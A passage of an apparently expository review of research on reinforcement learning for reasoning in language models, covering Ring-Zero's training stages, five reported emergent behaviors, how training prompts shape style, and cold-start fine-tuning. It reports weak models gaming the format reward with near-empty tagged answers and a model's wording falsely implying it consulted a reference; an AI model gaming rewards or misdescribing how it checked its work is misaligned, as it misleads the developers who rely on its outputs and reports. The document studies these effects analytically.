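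In the first of four training stages, the model wrote 16 responses to each question. Tang and colleagues calculated advantages as in GRPO but changed the clipping rule. The usual rule can stop a token from contributing to an update once its probability has moved too far, whereas theirs only limits the size of the contribution. They reasoned that a base model is unlikely to produce step-by-step working, so the rare tokens that begin it need strong reinforcement. They also gave every token equal weight, so that long correct responses counted for more than short ones, and raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens by repeated doubling.

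The second stage, *self-distillation*, shortened the model's responses. The trained model answered each question several times, and the researchers kept its shortest correct response. They then had the model identify redundant passages in that response, cut them, and fine-tuned the original base model on what remained.

Reinforcement resumed in the third stage, with each response's contribution divided by its length. Liu and colleagues blame this division for letting wrong responses grow longer. But when Tang and colleagues tested it on the smaller model, response length stayed flat, while weighting tokens equally made responses longer. The final stage sorted questions into three difficulty levels, each with its own length limit and system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the question), so that users could choose how long the model reasons.

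The table gives results on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition, averaged over 64 runs.

| Trillion-parameter model | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|
| After first-stage reinforcement | 84.2% |
| After self-distillation | 88.1% |
| After second-stage reinforcement | 92.5% |
| After third-stage reinforcement, low setting | 68.8% |
| After third-stage reinforcement, medium setting | 90.8% |
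| After third-stage reinforcement, high setting | 91.4% |

Ring-Zero performed well but scored below the best commercial models in Tang and colleagues' comparison, which reached about 98%. Its first-stage score still shows that a model can become very good at competition mathematics without a cold start or an elaborate template.

The last three rows complicate the idea that prompts stop mattering. Responses averaged 2,353 tokens on the low setting and 20,817 on the high one. The low average is well below the 4,000-token limit, so truncation alone does not explain it. Tang and colleagues used large-scale training to make the model's style depend on a prompt.

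### Five behaviors

Tang and colleagues report five behaviors that the trillion-parameter model developed "spontaneously", and conclude that hand-crafted designs for producing them are redundant.

The most colorful is a habit of human-like asides. The model wrote that it might be having a "brain fart", decided to "wing it", and praised its own ideas. One response, under the heading "Genius Idea", proposed to clear a chessboard in two moves, but by its own description the first move only turned one alternating row into another. Tang and colleagues suspect that these phrases come from internet forums in the pretraining data. This is plausible, and it would make the asides an example of wording that survived from pretraining.

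The second behavior is structuring responses as numbered steps with headings, such as "Understanding the Joint PMF and Its Support" in a probability problem. Some of the published responses have headings that begin with "Step 1" and others have plain numbers, but a few excerpts are ordinary prose.

Self-verification is a strategy, and at least some of the checks are real. In the same probability problem, the model derived a formula that must equal 1 when both its variables are zero, substituted the zeros, and confirmed that it did. The evidence is weaker in a problem about how much liquid a tank holds, where the model wrote "Looking up similar problems" and then stated the standard formula. Tang and colleagues describe no search tool, so the model was presumably recalling the formula, and the phrase imitates someone consulting a reference. The answer was correct, but the wording is misleading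 about how the model checked it.

In what Tang and colleagues call parallel reasoning, the model tried a second approach before settling on an answer. In their example, a bride steps forward for each red rose and back for each white one, with ten of each in random order, and the task is to find the probability that she enters the church. The model first assumed that she must get ten steps ahead, which would make the probability tiny. It then tried an "Alternative Approach" based on a known result about random walks and reached the correct answer, 10/11. The model therefore seems to have interpreted the question differently, and better, in its second approach.

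The fifth behavior, "context anxiety", means giving up near what the model treats as its length limit. One problem asked how many triangles appear in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn. After some exploration, the model cited "the time I've invested" and gave 20 as an educated guess, having counted only the smallest triangles. The right answer is 110, because the grid lines cross at 121 points, and each of the 110 points off the diagonal is the right-angled corner of one triangle.

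The reward explains this behavior without assuming that the model is anxious. A response that reaches the length limit before its closing tags gets no reward. A wrong guess in the right tags still gets the format reward, which is half of the maximum, and a correct guess gets the full reward. The format reward and the length limit together therefore taught the model when to stop reasoning. The seed format affected strategy as well as markup in the same run that Tang and colleagues present as evidence that such designs are unnecessary.

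The evidence for all five behaviors consists of selected excerpts. Tang and colleagues do not report how often each behavior occurred, how often it led to a correct answer, or which stage of training the excerpts came from. They also do not report looking for the same behaviors in a large sample of the base model's responses, so it is unclear from the excerpts which habits training created and which it made more common.

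### The smaller model needed help

The comparison between model sizes is closer to a test of Sutton's pattern. When Tang and colleagues trained the 104-billion-parameter model, they found it necessary to add a hand-designed reward to steer it towards structured formatting and self-verification. The trillion-parameter model needed no such reward. It also learned faster and reached a higher level:

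| Model | First-stage steps | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion parameters | 5,200 | 71.7% | 63.5% |
| 1 trillion parameters | 3,600 | 89.1% | 83.3% |

This matches the bitter lesson's prediction, since human guidance helped the smaller model and the larger one managed without it. But two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend. Tang and colleagues also do not specify the extra reward or show how the smaller model behaved without it, so it is hard to judge how much difference it made.

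Another of their results helps explain the gap. The smaller model scored 65.3% on AIME 2026 after its own first stage of reinforcement, but 78.0% when they instead fine-tuned its base model on the larger model's responses. It was evidently capable of better reasoning than it had learned through its own training, so the advantage of scale lay at least partly in finding good reasoning, as well as in being able to carry it out.

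That fits the selection view too. Suppose, for illustration, that the larger base model checks its work in 5% of its responses and the smaller one in 0.1%. With 16 rollouts per group, about 56% of the larger model's groups would contain at least one check, compared with only 1.6% of the smaller model's. The same algorithm could therefore make checking common in the larger model while almost never having a check to reward in the smaller one. Checking would then appear to emerge with scale, although both models did it before training. Researchers could measure the real rates by sampling the two base models before training.

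### A wider range, then better aim

Tang and colleagues also measured whether training let the model solve problems it previously could not. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call the early phase "discovery" and the later one "sharpening".

The early rise counts against the claim that reinforcement only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. In Zhao and colleagues' main run, by contrast, pass@64 fell slightly. A larger model trained on harder problems may have more unused ability to draw on.

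But 1,024 attempts are still a limited search. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 tries, its pass@1024 is about 1%. If training raises that rate to once in 1,000, pass@1024 rises to 64%. This would look like a new ability, even though training had made a very rare success a hundred times more common. Tang and colleagues describe their result similarly, saying that training unlocked reasoning patterns that were "dormant" after pretraining.

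Guessing can also distort pass@1024 because the measure allows so many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would reach a pass@1024 of about 64%. A base model that rambles without giving an answer could improve its score considerably just by learning to put a plausible number in the right place. On a test like this, part of the early rise could come from learning the answer format. The later plateau is easier to interpret. For most of the run, training made the model better at problems it could already solve occasionally.

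### What the developers supplied

The ancestry of Tang and colleagues' base model suggests that it had some reasoning ability from the start, although they describe it as lacking initial reasoning capabilities. According to the model card for *Ling-2.5-1T*, the released assistant from the same generation, the developers built the Ling 2.5 architecture by further training on top of Ling 2.0. In *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the Ling Team describes adding worked reasoning to the last 600 billion tokens of Ling 2.0's pretraining to "pre-activate" its reasoning. With that material, the trillion-parameter base model scored 82.8% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, compared with 67.4% without it. The smallest model in the family went from 2.1% to 43.8% on AIME 2025. The team reports that the advantage persisted through later fine-tuning and reinforcement.

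Ring-Zero's base model had very probably seen a great deal of step-by-step reasoning. The Ling 2.5 card does not specify which version of Ling 2.0 the developers started from, but related models support this conclusion. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes an earlier conversion that repeated Ling 2.0's late-pretraining strategy. The card for the next generation, *Ling-2.6-1T-base*, lists scores for its Ling 2.0 starting point that match those of the version trained on worked reasoning. Outsiders cannot check how much reasoning the base model saw, or in what formats, because, according to the European Open Source AI Index, the developers have not disclosed the pretraining data. The absence of human reasoning examples in Ring-Zero applies only to its reinforcement stages.

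Those stages also had a seed format. As in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, half of the reward was for using think and answer tags. That reward stayed in place throughout, so the tags' survival is not evidence that the format would persist without it. Ling 2.0's developers wanted the family's instant-answer models to avoid think tags, so they subtracted half a point whenever the tags appeared.

Tang and colleagues found that the format reward mattered when they compared two versions of it on the 104-billion-parameter model. The looser version required only the think tags. The stricter one required both pairs of tags and no text after the last tag. Under the looser version, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. When the researchers read the output, they found the model was giving its answer and then producing endless garbled text.

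Such text could spread because of how the algorithm assigns credit. Under the looser rule, a correct answer followed by gibberish earned as much as a correct answer alone, and the shared advantage reinforced the gibberish too. The training loss also gave longer responses more total weight, so a correct response with a long tail counted for more than one that stopped after the answer. The stricter rule prevented this by giving no credit to a response that failed to stop. Tang and colleagues used the stricter rule in every stage for both models, so they never tested whether a trillion-parameter model would manage without it. Their results on the smaller model suggest that leaving such details to training can fail badly.

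The prompt may also have contributed to the structured layout. Tang and colleagues emphasize that the layout appeared with no formatting instruction beyond "reason step by step", and the prompt they print for a sample problem asks only for that and a final answer in a box. Although this instruction is minimal, it is hard to discount because the layout is a series of headings that begin with the word "Step". They did not train a model without the phrase, so its contribution is unknown.

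Self-distillation went further, because it edited the reasoning itself. Tang and colleagues explain that this stage removed repeated verification, compressed long derivations and cut circular arguments. Every later version of the model learned from the edited text, so its concise style, and perhaps how often it checks its work, reflects what the researchers chose to keep. They had a good reason to intervene, because plain reinforcement produced reasoning that was hard to read and full of redundant text. Large-scale training alone did not make the reasoning concise. On easy questions that the model already answered correctly, its responses kept getting longer as training continued. When the researchers doubled the length limit on the smaller model from 16,000 tokens to 32,000, the responses became nearly twice as long, but the reward barely improved.

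Part of the claim still holds despite these qualifications. Neither the tags nor the phrase "step by step" instructs a model to substitute its answer back into the problem or to try another method. If the excerpts are at all typical, the trained model used such strategies anyway, and a developer would gain little by writing a template that required them. The case that training outgrows its starting format is therefore strongest for strategy and weaker for layout, and there is no case for markup.

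This is also a narrower claim than Silver and Sutton's. Tang and colleagues call the pretrained model's knowledge and "pattern library" a "rigid upper bound", which reinforcement can exploit but not exceed. A supporter of the selection view could accept this. On this account, large-scale training can outgrow the developer's template but not the range of reasoning that pretraining supplied.

### The comparison nobody has run

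To test whether scale makes a seed format irrelevant, researchers would have to train the same large model several times with clearly different formats. If the runs ended with similar wording and strategies, rather than each keeping its own, the influence of the starting format would have disappeared. Tang and colleagues trained their trillion-parameter model with one format, and ran all their controlled comparisons of training choices on the smaller model because of the cost.

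Nobody appears to have replicated the work or published a detailed criticism of it. In the weeks after publication, the Hugging Face page for *Ring-Zero* did not link to a model or dataset, which would make it harder for outsiders to sample the trained model and count the five behaviors. Repeating the training would be even harder because the original experiments ran on 320 Nvidia H200 processors.

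## The view that the training prompt leaves a lasting style

Tang and colleagues reported on only one format because training a trillion-parameter model is expensive. Taveekitworachai and colleagues used a small model, which is cheap enough to train several times, and compared copies trained with five different prompts. They found that the trained models wrote differently. They call the training prompt a "powerful yet understudied" part of reinforcement learning and suggest that developers use it to steer a model towards the style they want.

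This view shares the selection view's premise that a prompt matters because it changes what the model samples. *P^2O* (2026) measured this effect directly, using a frozen, partly trained model and 1,980 questions that were hard for it. The model gave six responses to each question alone and six more with an added template written by an automatic prompt optimizer. The templates restored the differences in reward that GRPO learns from, especially on questions the model had failed every time. Some of that recovery may be luck, since a second set of six attempts will sometimes succeed anyway. Still, the result suggests that a prompt can determine which questions a model learns from.

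Sutton's followers expect the template's influence to fade during large-scale training, so models that started with different prompts should end up writing in much the same way. Proponents of this view expect the models' styles to remain different at the end of training.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues ask whether prompts can lead models to "internalize distinct behaviors", which suggests habits that outlast the prompt. But their evidence comes mostly from models that still receive the prompt, which leaves open whether the models would stay different without it.

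### Five prompts for one model

Four of the five prompts ask the assistant to think, plan, write code or recall relevant knowledge before answering. The fifth asks it to list relevant examples, although the prompt supplies none. It comes from "null-shot" prompting, which tells a model to use examples that don't exist.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues used GRPO to train five copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, one copy per prompt. Each run generated at most 80,000 responses (eight for each of up to 10,000 problems), compared with about 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They set the KL coefficient to one millionth, so the penalty can hardly have preserved any copy's style. Half of the reward was for a correct answer, and half was for using exactly one pair of the tags named in the prompt, followed by answer tags.

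The reward climbed steeply for about 20 steps, probably while the models learned the tags, and then grew more slowly. The reward and response length curves looked similar under all five prompts. The final models still behaved differently, so Taveekitworachai and colleagues warn against judging a run by such curves.

They tested the models on three sets of competition mathematics problems, the programming benchmark HumanEval+, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The scores below are averages over the five benchmarks. The lengths are averages over the 613 mathematics questions, calculated from the published figures for each benchmark.

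| Prompt | Score before training | Score after training | Tokens per math response before | Tokens per math response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.62 | – | 939 | – |
| Think | 39.31 | 46.99 | 965 | 738 |
| Plan | 37.87 | 45.57 | 610 | 720 |
| Code | 37.50 | 46.62 | 678 | 757 |
| Knowledge | 40.23 | 43.99 | 873 | 756 |
| Examples | 26.05 | 47.60 | 903 | 728 |

Before training, every prompt lowered the average score. The examples prompt lowered it most because it made the model's HumanEval+ programs impossible to parse, so the model scored zero on that benchmark. After training, the examples model scored more than 21 points above its own prompted baseline, but only about 7 points above the base model without a prompt, which is the fairer comparison.

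Taveekitworachai and colleagues emphasize that the examples prompt did better than the usual thinking prompt, but the margin was only 0.61 points. The 2024 AIME benchmark has only 30 questions but counts for a fifth of the average, so one more correct answer there raises the average by 0.67 points. If each benchmark is a random sample of possible questions, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 3 points, or somewhat less because the models answered the same questions. The full range of averages, from 43.99 to 47.60, is only slightly wider than that, so the ranking of the prompts is weak evidence. The evidence that training improved the models is much stronger, since all five gained between 10.6 and 17.6 points on the 500-question MATH benchmark.

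Taveekitworachai and colleagues average response lengths across the four benchmarks for which they have them, giving each benchmark the same weight, and report a range from 774 tokens for the examples model to 1,078 for the knowledge model. They describe the examples model as the most efficient. But that gap depends heavily on the 30 AIME questions, where the examples model averaged 1,136 tokens and the thinking model 2,043. On MATH, the examples model's responses were longer than the thinking model's, at 686 tokens against 612. When every math question counts equally, training removed most of the difference that the prompts had made, narrowing the range from 355 tokens for the untrained model to 37 across the five trained models.

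### What the models wrote

To compare behavior, Taveekitworachai and colleagues gave the responses to a second language model, which decided whether each contained code, examples, recalled knowledge, a plan or step-by-step reasoning. They left out HumanEval+, so the remaining benchmarks contain 811 questions. The counts for the trained models were:

| Behavior found | Thinking model | Planning model | Coding model | Knowledge model | Examples model |
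|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 764 | 757 | 739 | 760 | 746 |
| Plan | 741 | 759 | 688 | 722 | 704 |
| Code | 34 | 23 | 602 | 14 | 21 |
| Recalled knowledge | 662 | 658 | 640 | 720 | 632 |
| Examples | 68 | 57 | 58 | 61 | 57 |

Four of the five models showed the behavior their prompt requested more often than any other model did, and Taveekitworachai and colleagues take this as evidence of distinct styles. The leads vary widely in size. The coding model used code in about three-quarters of its responses, and no other model did so in more than 5%. The knowledge model has a smaller but fairly clear lead. On their own requested behaviors, the planning model leads the thinking model by 18 responses out of 811, and the thinking model leads the knowledge model by four, which could easily be noise.

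The classifier's categories are part of the problem. A response counted as containing a plan if it clearly stated high-level steps, strategies or intentions, which most solutions to a competition problem do somewhere. A numbered plan between plan tags and a passing "first I'll factor this" both count as plans, so the test is poor at detecting the change in layout that the planning prompt was most likely to produce.

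The counts from before training are harder to use. Under the examples prompt, the classifier found step-by-step reasoning in 1,304 of the untrained model's responses, so there must have been more than 811 of them. Some untrained conditions must have included more responses than others, which means that differences between those counts and the ones in the table don't measure the effect of training.

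The classifier also counted instances of four strategies: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and *backward chaining*, which means working from the desired result towards the given facts. It found 262 instances of verification in the coding model's responses, 98 in the examples model's and between 110 and 150 in each of the other three models'. It found 2,450 instances of backward chaining in the planning model's responses and between 1,180 and 1,628 in each of the others'.

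The last figure may have the wrong label. In the published classifier instructions, the questions about backward chaining and subgoals are under each other's headings. If the same mix-up affected the counts, the planning model set about three subgoals per response and the other models between one and a half and two. That is easier to believe than a model working backwards three times in every answer, because training a model to plan would naturally lead it to set more subgoals.

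The published responses to one sample problem, which asks how many divisors 196 has, illustrate the differences. The thinking model factorizes 196 as 2² × 7², adds one to each exponent and multiplies to get 9. The planning model first lists two steps, finding the factorization and applying the formula, and then carries them out inside the answer tags. The knowledge and examples models do the same calculation as the thinking model inside tags with different names. All four models use the same strategy with different markup, and only the planning model's layout differs noticeably.

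### When the behavior did not match the prompt

The examples model tied with the planning model for the fewest responses containing examples. It kept its examples tags because the reward required them, but in the sample response they contain an ordinary derivation. Taveekitworachai and colleagues note that its writing resembles the thinking model's and suggest that a model may find behavior during training that is more effective than what the prompt requested. This is evidence for the view that models move away from their starting format during training, at least when the original instruction was hard to carry out.

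The coding model often did something similar, reasoning in ordinary language and then filling its code tags with a comment saying that no Python code was necessary because it had solved the problem analytically. Taveekitworachai and colleagues do not count these cases. If the classifier accepted some of the comments as code, the figure of 602 overstates how often the model used a program to solve a problem.

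A related model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, followed the coding prompt much more faithfully, with worse results. After training with the thinking prompt, it scored 68.8% on MATH and used no code. After training with the coding prompt, it used code constantly and scored 26.8%, slightly below its 27.6% before training. On the divisor problem, it writes a loop that tests every number up to 196 and then states that there are 9 divisors. Taveekitworachai and colleagues don't describe an interpreter that could run the loop, so the model had to answer without the program's output. The coding format apparently replaced written working that would have helped it. This is the study's clearest case of a seed format affecting strategy, and it shows that a bad format can persist through training.

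Weaker models learned to earn the format reward and little else. After training with the planning prompt, Qwen2.5-3B averaged nine tokens per response on each of the three math benchmarks, barely enough for the tags, and answered every question wrong. It had scored 49.4% on MATH before training. Llama 3.1-8B averaged 32 tokens after training with the planning prompt and 24 with the thinking prompt. Taveekitworachai and colleagues call the planning results reward hacking.

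GRPO makes this outcome likely for a weak model. Before training, Llama solved 8% of MATH problems with the thinking prompt. At that rate, about half of all groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer (0.92⁸ is 0.51), and within those groups only the tags can make one response score higher than another. A very short response with the right tags is the safest way to get half of the reward. Attempting the problem risks running too long or breaking the format, and rarely earns anything extra.

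### Separating the prompt from the reward

The rewarded tags changed along with the instruction, so the coding model's heavy use of code may come more from the reward than from the prompt. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the prompts and remove the format reward.

In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in a different setting. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 13 templates in a single run, picking one at random for each question. Some templates asked for think and answer tags, some for free-form reasoning, and some for a solution followed by a separate check inside its own tags. Normally they also rewarded the model for using the tags each template required. When they removed these rewards but kept the templates, the model mostly wrote free-form solutions regardless of the template's instructions. They base this on reading the responses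 and give no counts.

On that evidence, an instruction that the model isn't rewarded for following may have little effect even while it is still in the prompt. The result doesn't apply directly to the five-prompt study, because Lu and colleagues' model saw many templates, several of which allowed free-form solutions. A model that sees only one instruction doesn't get the same chance to learn that it can ignore that instruction.

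Another weakness is that Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained only one model per prompt and evaluated each once, with one random seed. Dang and colleagues' bandit theorem shows that chance alone can decide which of several equally good formats a model settles on, so two runs with the same prompt might also end up with different styles. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the difference in verification, for example, comes from the prompts. Chance much less plausibly explains the gap of 602 to 34 in the use of code.

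### Three templates and one level of accuracy

Liu and colleagues varied the template but rewarded only correct answers in every case. They compared the DeepSeek-R1 template, a shorter one that asks the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box, and the bare question with no template.

They first measured how much these choices matter before training. The scores are averages over five math benchmarks.

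| Template | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Step by step, with a box | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| None | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The R1 template reduced the larger model's score from 38.2% to zero. The weights were identical in both tests, so the model still had its mathematical ability, but the unfamiliar template made it much worse at using that ability. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's developers had pretrained it on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question its most familiar prompt.

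Liu and colleagues trained only the 1.5-billion-parameter model with all three templates. They also used four question sets, ranging from 57,000 diverse problems to 2,000 basic arithmetic exercises. With a suitable question set, the model reached an average score of about 40% under each template. They conclude that the template destroys ability that training then reconstructs, and that researchers should be careful about crediting reinforcement learning with the whole gain.

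The template still mattered. With the R1 template, the model's accuracy levelled off lower when it trained on narrower question sets. With the step-by-step template, the best result came from training on 8,000 grade-school problems, which were much easier than the test questions. Liu and colleagues explain that when the template suits the model, training only has to reinforce what the model already does well, whereas a mismatched template leaves more to learn and so requires a wider range of questions. The choice of prompt can therefore have a lasting effect on accuracy when the training data can't make up for it.

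The main result supports the view that the template's effect on accuracy fades with training, but Liu and colleagues did not compare the styles of the three trained models. A score measures only how often the final answer is right. If one model writes numbered plans, another writes running prose, and each solves 40% of the questions, their scores are the same even though a reader could easily tell their responses apart. The two models could even reach that score without solving any of the same questions.

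In the five-prompt study, the thinking and coding models had similar average scores, 46.99 and 46.62, but the classifier found code in 34 responses from the thinking model and 602 from the coding model. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the prompt had made no difference. It would also be a mistake to infer different styles from different scores, because two models with the same style can score differently if one makes more errors.

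Liu and colleagues' templates were also unlikely to produce very different strategies, because they differ in their tags, their wording and the box around the answer, and none specifies a method. If the templates mainly affected how easily the model could begin to answer, one would expect similar accuracy. An instruction to write a program changes much more, as the results for Qwen2.5-Coder show.

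### Short and long instructions

A more detailed prompt gives training more to preserve. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025), the third report of the STILL project, compared two prompts that required the same tags. The short one closely followed DeepSeek's. The long one also listed things to do while reasoning, such as analyzing the question, brainstorming, verifying the current step and going back to earlier ones, and it told the assistant to use casual phrases such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "I wonder".

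The experiment used Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained separately with the short and long prompts and without a KL penalty. Both prompts used the same tags, so the format reward did not favor either one, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the five-prompt study. The 7-billion-parameter model reached similar accuracy with both prompts but gave shorter responses with the long one. The smaller model did better with the short prompt, perhaps because it had trouble following the longer instructions.

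The difference in length is evidence that the instruction had a continuing effect. Responses were shorter, although a prompt that asks for brainstorming, checking and second thoughts might be expected to lengthen them. Chen, Min and colleagues interpret the result as more efficient reasoning, in which the model follows the guidance instead of digressing, and they recommend detailed prompts for this reason. The model may instead have learned to write "wait" and "double check" in the right places without doing much checking. The researchers do not report how often the two models used these phrases or actually verified a step, so both explanations remain possible.

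In a separate experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, words related to verification, reflection and correction were already present before the first update and became more common during training. The researchers take the early occurrences as a sign that the base model already had these habits. But they don't specify which prompt the model received. If it was the long one, which they recommend, some early uses of words like "wait" may have come from the model following the prompt's instructions.

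Length is a coarse measure. In the five-prompt study, responses with nearly the same average length had very different contents. A difference in length still rules out the simplest form of convergence, in which two prompts lead to indistinguishable models.

### Thinking before every search

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, changed only the prompt for models that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Their "Slow Thinking" prompt told the model to reason inside think tags every time it received new information. The "Fast Thinking" prompt omitted this instruction and told the model to use the search results directly. Training used PPO in both cases, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the stored one.

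Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B answered 40.3% of questions correctly after training with the slow prompt and 42.2% with the fast one. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the scores were 28.9% and 29.7%. The fast prompt's advantage was not consistent, since the larger model did better with the slow prompt on two of the seven benchmarks. These scores add little evidence about accuracy beyond Liu and colleagues' result.

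The difference in behavior was much larger. Early in training, the slow-prompt model wrote a sensible thought before each search. Later it produced repeated or meaningless think tags but still gave correct answers. Eventually the number of tags surged, and the model stopped making valid searches or replied that it could not answer. This happened at both model sizes, but only with the slow prompt.

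Think tags multiplied even though the reward gave no credit for them. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the algorithm credited the tags for correct answers that they merely accompanied. The number of tags correlated moderately with reward (0.43) in the ten steps before the collapse, compared with roughly zero during stable training, but ten steps is a short period from which to infer a cause. The comparison between the prompts is stronger evidence, because the tags multiplied only where the prompt had introduced them.

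This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, whose model dropped its tags once they stopped rewarding tag use. The difference is probably due to how many prompts each model saw. Lu and colleagues mixed templates with and without tags, so their model regularly produced free-form solutions and could start doing so for every question. The slow prompt always included the instruction to use think tags. When almost every rollout contains tags, checking only the answer puts little pressure on the model to drop them, and small random updates can make them more common.

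Xu and colleagues' result also shows that a prompt can affect more than style. It can introduce a habit that looks harmless for much of a training run and later causes the run to fail. The same instruction might be useful in mathematics, where longer reasoning often helps, so the result is weak evidence about whether think tags are a good idea in general.

### Taking the prompt away

None of these comparisons shows whether a style has become part of the model, because Taveekitworachai and colleagues kept each model's training prompt in place during evaluation. The planning model, for example, was still being told to plan.

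To see what is missing, let s(m, p) be the share of responses that begin with a numbered plan when model m receives prompt p. The five-prompt study compares s(planning model, planning prompt) with s(thinking model, thinking prompt). Any difference between these combines what the models learned with what the prompts are telling them to do at that moment. To test internalization, researchers need to give both models the same neutral prompt and calculate

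s(planning model, neutral) − s(thinking model, neutral)

If the planning model begins with a plan 85% of the time and the thinking model 10%, planning has become a habit. If the figures are 11% and 10%, the planning model was only following its instruction. Researchers could repeat the calculation for tags, phrases and strategies, and the results may differ. They would also want several training runs per prompt to see how much the difference varies by chance. For the Qwen2.5 models, the neutral prompt could be the bare question, since Liu and colleagues found that these models answered every bare question.

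If every training question comes with the same prompt asking for a plan, a model that always plans and a model that plans only when asked will give the same responses and earn the same reward. Which one training produces depends on how the updates affect responses to prompts not used in training. Base models already follow instructions to some extent, which favors a model that plans only when asked. But the same weights produce the responses to every prompt, so some of the planning will probably carry over to prompts that don't ask for it.

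Lu and colleagues describe the spread in terms of gradients, the directions in which training moves the model's weights. For template k, they split the gradient into two parts:

Gₖ = G_shared + ξₖ

On this view, each training update has two parts: a shared part that improves reasoning under any template, and a part ξₖ that is specific to the wording, layout and format reward of template k. Training with one template adds the same kind of ξₖ at every step, so its effects can build up. With many templates, the template-specific parts point in different directions and partly cancel. This is a reasonable account of how a single prompt could leave a lasting trace, but it is not backed by separate measurements of the two parts.

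Their trained model learned to choose a layout according to the prompt, much as Tang and colleagues' model learned to adjust the length of its reasoning, and had no single lasting layout. Given the same algebra question with three templates, a single checkpoint wrote free-form reasoning, then tagged reasoning, then a solution with a separate check, as each template required. All three responses relied on the same property of the cube roots of unity, with small differences in how they reached it. Accuracy was also similar across templates. One would expect this flexibility when training rewards different formats for different prompts, but the result doesn't show what happens after training with only one format.

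*ROAM-GRPO* (2026) varies the prompt during training to elicit other ways of solving a problem, and combines this with self-distillation. A 2-billion-parameter model trained this way used more distinct methods on difficult math problems. Training was not fully stable, and ROAM-GRPO did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO on pass@16. Still, the result suggests that prompts can influence the strategies a model learns as well as the layout of its answers.

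An older experiment comes closer to the missing test. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) trained language models to complete household tasks in a text-based game using one prompt wording, and tested them with three others. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 90% of the time with the training wording and between 72% and 79% with the other three. A smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, fell from 93% to between 74% and 89%. Some of what these models learned was evidently tied to the prompt, though most carried over. The experiment measured success, not style, so it cannot show whether a planning or coding habit would carry over equally well.

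The five-prompt study may also include an accidental removal test. On GPQA, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B had exactly the same score (24.24%) and average response length (534.29 tokens) with no prompt as with each of the five prompts. The 3-billion-parameter and Coder models show the same pattern. The prompts changed responses so much on every other benchmark that they probably never reached the model on GPQA. If the trained models were tested the same way, they wrote their GPQA responses without the training prompt.

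In that case, the most informative model is the 3-billion-parameter one that had learned to write nine tokens and stop. It averaged 275 tokens on GPQA and solved 59.1% of the HumanEval+ problems, compared with 62.8% before training, so it evidently didn't use the empty format for everything. The habit either depended on the prompt or was limited to questions that looked like the math it had trained on. The published figures don't show which, but researchers could find out without further training by having the existing models answer the same math questions without the prompts.

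## Do worked examples before reinforcement constrain it more than prompts do?

The evidence mostly suggests that worked examples constrain reinforcement more than prompts do. Developers can delete a training prompt at any time, and a habit that depends on the prompt may disappear with it. Fine-tuning on worked examples before reinforcement, called a cold start, is harder to undo because it changes the model's weights, which produce the response to every prompt. Reinforcement therefore begins from a different model. Examples can narrow the range of reasoning a model learns through reinforcement, but with an important exception: examples that show a model checking its work and abandoning failed attempts can widen that range. The evidence is also indirect, because nobody appears to have taught one model the same format by instruction and by examples, and then trained the two versions identically.

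### What fine-tuning does to every token

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the quantity that fine-tuning minimizes as

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its worked solution, N is the number of examples, and π is the probability that the model gives to the solution. The log probability of a solution is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Fine-tuning therefore makes every token in the example more likely at its position, and the alternatives less likely overall, whether the token belongs to a tag, an "Okay", a line of algebra or a final check. Reinforcement also weights every token in a rollout equally, but it raises the probability of tokens in right rollouts and lowers it in wrong ones, so its effects on a habit that both share roughly cancel. Fine-tuning has no wrong rollouts, so its effects on such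 a habit don't cancel.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement also differ in how quickly they make a rare format common. The idealized learner that Sinha and colleagues analyzed has one adjustable parameter per format. If it knows only formats A and B, and every example uses B, fine-tuning raises the log-odds of B against A at a rate of 2(1 − p), where p is B's current share. Reinforcement raises them at a rate of 2p(1 − p)d, where d is B's lead in accuracy. With B at 1% and a lead of 30 percentage points, the rate is 1.98 for fine-tuning and about 0.006 for reinforcement. Real models share parameters between formats and use different step sizes for the two stages, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But it explains why a few thousand examples can establish a format that reinforcement would take a very long time to find.

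Fine-tuning on worked examples makes whatever they leave out rarer, so reinforcement has fewer chances to reward it. If developers use a KL penalty, they usually measure drift from the fine-tuned model, so the penalty helps preserve the style of the examples.

A forceful prompt could skew the samples just as badly, and reinforcement under that prompt would face the same shortage. But a prompt can only elicit what the model can already do, whereas examples can teach a procedure that the model would not follow on request. Behavior learned from examples also doesn't need an instruction in the prompt. When Yu and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model with and without the instruction to think first, its scores on general visual questions barely changed. This only hints that the model's habits had become independent of the prompt, because the test measured accuracy rather than style and the model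 had not yet gone through reinforcement.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

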